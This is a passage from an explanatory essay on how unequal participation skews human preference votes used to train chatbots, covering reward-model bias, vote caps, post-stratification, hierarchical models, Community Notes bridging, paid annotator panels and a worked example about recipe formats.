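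An overall audit score can also hide opposite errors. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading open reward models on stereotypes. The models tended to score racial and religious stereotypes low but gender and occupational stereotypes high, which partly cancelled out in the total. A model's rank on standard benchmarks didn't predict its bias about gender or occupations. It is therefore unwise to summarise a reward model as "fair" or "biased". The results don't show whether the stereotypes came from voters, annotators or the original language model.

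Training can also exaggerate voters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. For each feature, they compared models' choices with the majority view of three human judges on 100 pairs of answers. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and the reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

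People showed only a slight preference for jargon in the training data, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A small preference among voters can therefore become a stronger one in the model. However, the judges in the test weren't the people who labelled the training data, so some of the 39.4% may reflect disagreement between the two groups rather than an effect of training. The rewritten answers also exaggerated each feature, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary answers.

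### Do frequent voters care more?

One defence of unequal influence is that people who vote tend to care more about the outcome and should therefore count for more. Equal votes can produce a bad result when the stakes are unequal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly improves its answers for the majority but badly hurts students who need the money.

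The same paper proves that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. A comparison shows which answer someone preferred, but not how much the difference mattered to them.

Standard training may even give less weight to people with strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the usual method weights each person's tastes by how unpredictable their choices are. On a given pair, the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first answer. Someone who would pick it 95% of the time gets about a fifth of the weight of someone who is equally likely to pick either. People with strong preferences can offset this only by voting more.

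The defence holds only if the number of votes people cast is a reasonable measure of how much they care about the particular choice. In the example with groups A and B, the population as a whole would be better off with Y if everybody cared equally. X would bring the greater total benefit if each member of group A cared more than about 1.6 times as much as each member of group B. Giving group A 60% of the votes would be exactly right if its members cared 3.5 times as much.

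Voting takes only a click, so votes are a poor measure of how strongly people care. People with a faint preference can vote as easily as people with a strong one, and some may vote often out of habit, boredom or enjoyment of the site. The busiest voter in Mills's data cast 767 votes a day and can't have cared deeply about each one. Many Reddit users also vote on posts they haven't opened. *Users as Annotators* allows for casual users who choose between two answers at random. Random clicking is quick, so such users could easily be among the most frequent voters.

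Because Reddit allows only one vote per comment, someone who urgently needs the right answer has no more influence on a comment's score than someone who finds the comment mildly amusing. Frequent voters gain extra influence by voting in other threads, where they may have nothing at stake. In the college example, a low-income student would gain influence by rating answers about essays and dormitories, but those ratings wouldn't show that the grant mattered. Students who work long hours might also have less time to give feedback.

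The defence is more plausible in arenas, where people have to write a prompt and should read two answers before they vote. Someone who does this every week probably cares about comparing chatbots, but that doesn't show how much the difference between two particular answers matters to them. Huang and colleagues suggest asking arena voters how confident they are. Asking how much the choice matters to them would be more direct, though people could exaggerate to gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

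Whether frequent voters deserve extra weight also depends on why a developer consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes using people's judgements as evidence from giving people the authority to decide. If votes are evidence about which answer is correct, frequent voters could earn extra weight by being right more often, which a developer can check. The paper argues that voters should be a representative sample if their authority comes from standing in for the public. People with more at stake, such as the students who need Pell Grants, might be entitled to a larger say, but a count of clicks doesn't record what anyone has at stake.

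## Correcting the skew by weighting votes or asking other people

A developer can reduce the extra weight of frequent voters with little effort, as long as the data include who cast each vote. Making up for people who rarely or never vote takes more effort, because it requires facts about the voters, a different way of counting, or answers from people who wouldn't have voted on their own.

### Limiting each person's votes

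A cap limits how many of each person's votes count. In Mills's Reddit data, users with more than 100 votes cast 68% of the total. A cap of 100 would have cut their share to about 41%. A cap of 10 would have cut it to 14%, but left only about a sixth of all votes.

The "one person, one voice" method keeps every vote but gives each person the same total weight. As *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* points out, this is equivalent to picking a person at random and then picking one of that person's comparisons at random.

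Giving each person equal weight can make some data worse. For a quarter of the accounts in Mills's data, the only recorded vote was the automatic upvote on a link they had submitted themselves. Accounts with one vote cast 1% of the votes, but equal weighting would give them a third of the influence, mostly for supporting their own links. It would also let one hasty click from a one-time voter count as much as another person's 500 votes combined. A sensible compromise is to remove automatic votes and then set a cap of perhaps 50 votes per person, which limits the heaviest voters' influence without giving so much weight to single clicks.

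A cap helps when the skew comes from some people casting more votes than others, but not when it comes from some people being more likely to vote at all. In the example with two groups, group A is 30% of the population but casts 60% of the votes, and answer X gets 60% support although only 45% of the population prefers it. If everyone votes but each member of A casts 3.5 times as many votes as each member of B, giving each person equal weight brings support for X back to 45%. If instead members of A are 3.5 times as likely to vote and each voter votes once, a cap changes nothing, because nobody exceeds it and 60% of the voters still belong to A.

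If capping the number of votes counted per person doesn't change the result, heavy and light voters may agree. But people who vote may still differ from people who don't, and the capped votes can't show that difference.

Per-voter caps need reliable voter identifiers, which the Stanford scores lack. In datasets with only session identifiers, such as the French arena's and Arena's 2025 release, returning visitors would get a new allowance each session. Sites that identify accounts still have to watch for people who open several to get around the cap.

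### Weighting groups to match the population

Post-stratification reweights votes so that each group of voters counts in proportion to its share of the target population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the votes. The table applies this to 1,000 votes from the same example.

| Group | Share of population | Share of votes | Weight | Votes for X | Weighted votes for X |
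|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 480 of 600 | 240 |
| B | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 120 of 400 | 210 |

The weighted total is 450 out of 1,000, so support for X returns to 45%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on the 400 votes from group B. For votes with different weights w, the formula for the effective number becomes

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (600 × 0.5² + 400 × 1.75²) ≈ 727

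The usual margin of error therefore grows from 3.1 to about 3.6 percentage points, and much more if the same people vote repeatedly. If 100 people cast ten votes each, and each person's votes all express one fixed taste, the effective sample size is about 73 and the margin is more than 11 points.

Large weights are a warning sign that the result depends heavily on a few votes. If group A had cast 95% of the votes, each vote from B would need a weight of 14, and the result from the 1,000 votes would be only about as precise as one from 100 equally weighted votes. If nobody from B had voted, weighting could not correct for their absence.

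A more serious failure can't be detected from the votes. Post-stratification assumes that a group's voters have the same preferences as its nonvoters. Suppose 30% of B's voters prefer X but only 20% of its nonvoters do, and almost all of B doesn't vote. If A's nonvoters resemble its voters, about 38% of the population prefers X (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). Weighting still gives 45%, so it removes only 15 of the original 22 points of error.

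Finer groups reduce this problem only if their defining traits are related to the preference in question. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Age, sex and education are usually chosen because censuses record them, whether or not they explain who likes long answers. A site's operators could also weight votes by how often people visit and what they read, since they can see these habits even for readers who don't vote. This would at least compare voters with silent readers who use the site in a similar way.

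The best test of weighting is to compare the weighted result with something already known about the whole population. In the larger Indian vaccination survey, the weighted estimate was still off by 37 points. Forums rarely have an official figure for this comparison, but they can compare frequent voters with occasional ones in the same group. If occasional voters in group B like X less than frequent voters do, members who never vote may like it even less. That would be a reason to distrust the 45%, but it wouldn't be enough to calculate the right answer.

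### Small groups and hierarchical models

Matching the population on several traits at once soon leaves too few votes in each group. HUMAINE, the paid study of American and British chatbot users, recorded age, ethnicity and politics. Combining all its categories would make 96 groups. Its 28 models can form 378 pairs, so its roughly 24,000 comparisons would average fewer than one per pair in each group.

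Petrova and colleagues instead used a hierarchical model, which estimates all the groups together and pulls uncertain results towards the overall average. A simplified version of the idea is

estimate = (n × group's result + k × overall result) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of votes from the group, and k sets the strength of the pull toward the overall figure. If 8 of the 10 voters in a small group prefer X, the overall figure is 50%, and k is 30, the estimate for the group is 57.5%. If 800 out of 1,000 preferred X, the estimate would be 79%, because the pull has less effect on a group with more votes. A full hierarchical model estimates the strength of the pull from the data and makes it weaker when the groups differ a lot.

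HUMAINE's model also adjusts for each of the three traits separately instead of estimating all 96 combinations. Petrova and colleagues averaged these adjustments using census shares to get a ranking for the two countries' populations. Adjusting for traits separately makes good use of limited data, but it misses any taste specific to a particular combination, such as one common among older Democrats but not among older people or Democrats in general.

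The pull towards the average makes a small group with unusual preferences look more ordinary than it is until enough of its members have voted. Analysts can check for this by repeating the calculation with a weaker pull. If the group's favourite changes, the ranking depends more on the pull than on the group's votes.

The same method works for individuals if each has given several ratings or votes. *PEBS* (2026) used the participant identifiers in the international PRISM study to adjust a reward model's scores to individual raters. Nearly all participants had rated the six answers that PEBS required. Arena's voters in summer 2024 averaged about two votes each, so most individual estimates there would stay close to the overall average.

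### Bridging between people who usually disagree

Post-stratification requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter, whereas bridging uses the votes to infer who usually disagrees, then favours whatever gets support from both sides. Its best-known use is Community Notes, where volunteers on the social network X add explanations to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version relied on a simple majority.

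The current system predicts each rating with a formula that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term, μ, is the average of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale estimated from past ratings. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the formula predicts a better rating. The scale usually corresponds to political orientation, although the estimate uses no data on anyone's politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. X publishes a note only if this term reaches 0.40 and the note passes several further checks.

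Once the raters' positions are fixed, finding a note's helpfulness is like drawing the best straight line through its ratings, with those positions on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is fₙ. Subtracting the average level and the raters' generosity from the line's height at the middle of the axis gives iₙ. The table shows two invented notes, each with ratings from 80 people at position −0.5 and 20 people at position +0.5.

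| Note | Helpful, according to the 80 | Helpful, according to the 20 | Helpful overall | Height of the line in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

A simple count would put P first, but bridging puts Q first. Having more voters gives the larger side no advantage here, because the line has to pass through each side's average rating.

Bridging therefore limits the advantage of voting more, but it doesn't recover what the population prefers. In the example with groups A and B, if the two groups are equally far from the middle, support for X comes out at 55%, halfway between A's 80% and B's 30%, whichever group votes more. Most of the population prefers Y, but X still wins because bridging gives the two groups equal weight when B is more than twice as large as A. The computer also infers the middle of the scale from the people who happen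 to rate, so a lopsided voter pool can move it.

X also requires more evidence when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that X's settings have the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note with ten ratings has to beat the level predicted from generosity and viewpoint by 0.76 on average, while a note with 100 has to beat it by only 0.44. This protects readers from flukes, but it holds back many notes that people on both sides like. Of some 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed the other main checks, a third would qualify if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never get them, because raters move on within a day or two.

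As a result, X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Meta's similar system had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. The writing makes some difference, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones over seven months, but that most notes of both kinds never got enough ratings.

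### Heavy voters in Community Notes

Bridging doesn't stop a few people from doing most of the rating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of the raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were also the most partisan. Raters as a whole leaned slightly towards the Democrats, but this group leaned towards the Republicans. (The researchers inferred people's politics from which party's posts they defended, so these are patterns of rating, not declared loyalties.)

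The team then reran X's published code without the ten most active raters. Of 152,565 public notes, 4,587 (3%) no longer qualified, even though the ten people were fewer than one in 100,000 of the raters. Some of the notes may have failed only because they had fewer ratings, since X requires stronger support for notes with few ratings. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the change came from these ten people's opinions. The simulation also rescored old notes, whose status X normally locks after two weeks.

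Nudo and colleagues suggest capping activity or giving very active raters less weight. X already does something similar by recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it needs more ratings. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.

Because contributors choose which notes to rate, X also asks randomly selected contributors to rate some notes, and it can block a note if these ratings differ too much from the rest. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, helped introduce this check after showing that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between opposing sides.

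Solicited ratings can also help test a new counting method. Laprevotte proposed publishing notes whose support was stronger than that of several notes X had already published. Applied to past data, the rule added 35,945 notes. Solicited ratings were 85.8% favourable for the added notes and 86.5% favourable for notes that only X's method had published. Without these ratings, it would have been hard to tell whether the new rule had added good notes that X had missed or just lowered the standard.

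Even so, the people X asks have chosen to join Community Notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists the entry requirements, which include six months of activity on X and a verified phone number. Random selection corrects for volunteers choosing which notes to rate, but their opinions may still differ from those of people who never joined.

### Using bridging on preference data

To find out which people usually disagree with each other, a developer needs records in which many people judged the same things and each person judged many things. Arena votes rarely meet either condition, because a visitor is normally the only person to see a particular pair of answers, and most visitors vote too seldom to estimate where they stand relative to other voters. Reddit has suitable records, since hundreds of users vote on the same comments, but it doesn't release them.

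Even with the right records, a bridging scale might not capture the disagreement a developer cares about. Caoui's analysis suggests that Arena's voters differ mainly over style, so a scale fitted to their votes might run from people who like long, formatted answers to people who prefer plain ones. Bridging would then favour answers that both groups accept, but do little to balance religious or political views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single scale "to avoid overfitting". Extra scales could reflect chance patterns in the data, and Selvam and colleagues add that they could pick up tone or humour instead of ideology.

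Bridging suits some uses of preference data better than others. Someone choosing a chatbot's default reply to a political question might well want one that both sides consider fair. But if half the users want a table and half want a paragraph, offering both would be better than looking for a compromise.

### Asking people who would not have voted

The only direct way to learn what people who don't vote prefer is to ask them. A site can invite a random sample of its readers to compare two answers, much as X solicits ratings from its contributors. The site then knows how many people it invited and how many answered, which it can't learn from ordinary votes. Letting more people vote is easier but less informative. In September 2025, Meta began testing a feature that let anyone rate its notes. This could bring in more voters, but people would still choose whether to take part.

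A developer that wants to represent a whole country has to recruit outside its own site. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes two such efforts by Meta, a survey and a training dataset. For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each sample matched its country's adults in age, sex, education and region, and the American sample also matched them in race.

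Participants saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model, and the researchers chose the other three to express different values. For example, some answers stressed religion, family and authority while others stressed reason and individual choice, and some stressed economic security while others stressed self-expression. The researchers scored each participant by the values in the answers they picked, then scored 21 AI models by the values in the models' own answers to the same requests.

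People within each country differed widely, but the models were much alike, and nearly all of their English answers leaned towards reason and self-expression. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike what chatbots normally write, because the scores left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues excluded those choices because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other answers, which would have tilted the scores. The survey is good evidence that people's values vary more than the models' do, but weaker evidence of how many people are unhappy with the models.

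The result also shows that recruiting a representative panel isn't enough, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. When the researchers had a model write four answers in the ordinary way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the same model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The dataset has stable annotator identifiers, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. These features allow caps, weighting and even a form of bridging, none of which is possible with the Stanford scores.

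### Who joins a paid panel

Community Alignment's annotators were much harder to balance than the survey's participants. Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators in each country to match its users of generative AI, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Every annotator needed some English to read the instructions, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling outside the United States.

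The team recruited more people from under-represented groups in a second round, then selected a subset of annotators balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. This subset contains 2,215 people and leaves out almost two-fifths of the annotators. The researchers couldn't balance it by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. HUMAINE's census adjustment left out both education and sex.

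Quality checks also affect who is represented. Meta removed more than 350 annotators who had repeatedly failed them. HUMAINE used an AI model to detect low-effort messages and excluded people after three warnings, which affected fewer than 1.6% of participants. These checks remove bad data, but they also favour patient people who write detailed messages, and who may like longer answers than the average user.

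Payment changes how people behave as well as who takes part. Paid annotators are more likely to read both answers in full, whereas someone looking for a recipe may skim the first few lines. Meta's survey participants judged answers to requests they hadn't written, so they had no use for the answers. In Community Alignment, people could write their own prompts, but the instructions asked for topics that were important to them or reflected their values. This is a good way to study disagreement, but it probably produces fewer practical questions, such as how to fix a printer, than ordinary use does.

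*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the more basic objection that some choices don't reflect any real preference, because people who have to choose will do so even when they don't care. The paper recommends building checks for this into preference datasets. One such check would be to show people the same two answers again some days later, in the opposite order. If many of them switched, many of the votes would be arbitrary, and reweighting the panel to match a census wouldn't fix that.

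The design of the task also affects what a model learns from the panel. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which the rating scale, the way disagreement was handled and the raters' demographics all changed a trained model's behaviour. A developer who replaces arena voters with a panel usually changes several of these at once, so a different result doesn't prove that the arena voters were unrepresentative.

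### What new answers cost

Volunteers' votes cost a developer little beyond running the site and the models. A typical HUMAINE session took about 15 minutes, which cost £2.25 at £9 an hour. At that rate, its roughly 24,000 comparisons would have cost about £54,000 in pay, before recruitment fees and computing.

Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, the pay would be $1.40 to $4.50 per comparison, or about $330,000 to $1 million for the whole dataset. A cost that high would give a small company reason to download free votes instead.

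A small sample can be enough to check a large collection of votes. Asking 400 people a yes-or-no question gives a margin of error of about five percentage points and would cost £900 at HUMAINE's rate. A developer could afford that even without the budget to replace the votes.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company wants to train a recipe assistant for everyone who reads a cooking forum in a given month, including people who never vote or log in. It needs to know if readers prefer short recipes (X) or step-by-step ones (Y). The data it can get determines which skews in the votes it can correct.

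| Data available | Possible correction | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Public scores | none that adjusts for who voted | heavy voters and silent readers |
| Votes with session identifiers | a cap for each visit | people who return often, and silent readers |
| Votes with account identifiers | a cap for each account, or bridging if enough people voted on the same items | readers who never vote |
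| Accounts, plus facts about all readers | post-stratification | silent readers who differ from similar voters |
| Answers from randomly invited readers | a direct check on the votes | invited readers who don't answer |

With only the public scores, the company can't make any of these corrections. It can still use the votes if it describes them as the choices of the forum's voters, not of all readers.

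Suppose the forum's owners then agree to share voting records and visit logs. Daily readers make up 30% of the readership but cast 60% of the votes, even after a cap. Of 1,000 capped votes, 60% favour short recipes. The share is 80% among daily readers' votes and 30% among occasional readers' votes. Weighting the two groups by their share of the readership reduces the overall figure to 45%, which changes the company's preferred format from short recipes to step-by-step ones.

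To check this result, the forum asks 1,600 randomly chosen readers, logged in or not, which recipes they prefer. 400 answer, and 38% of them prefer short recipes. That is further below 45% than sampling error would normally explain, so silent readers probably like short recipes even less than voters with similar reading habits do. The company should train the assistant to give step-by-step recipes by default, and could offer a short version to the large minority who want one.

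When the company publishes the dataset, it should name the target population and say how many people voted, what share of the votes the most active 10% cast, and where it set the cap. It should also give the weights and the effective number of votes, which is 727 at most. Above all, it should report that 1,200 of the 1,600 invited readers didn't answer. The share of invited readers who prefer short recipes to step-by-step ones could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of those 1,200 do, to about 85%, if they all do. Neither extreme is likely, but the 400 answers alone can't rule them out.
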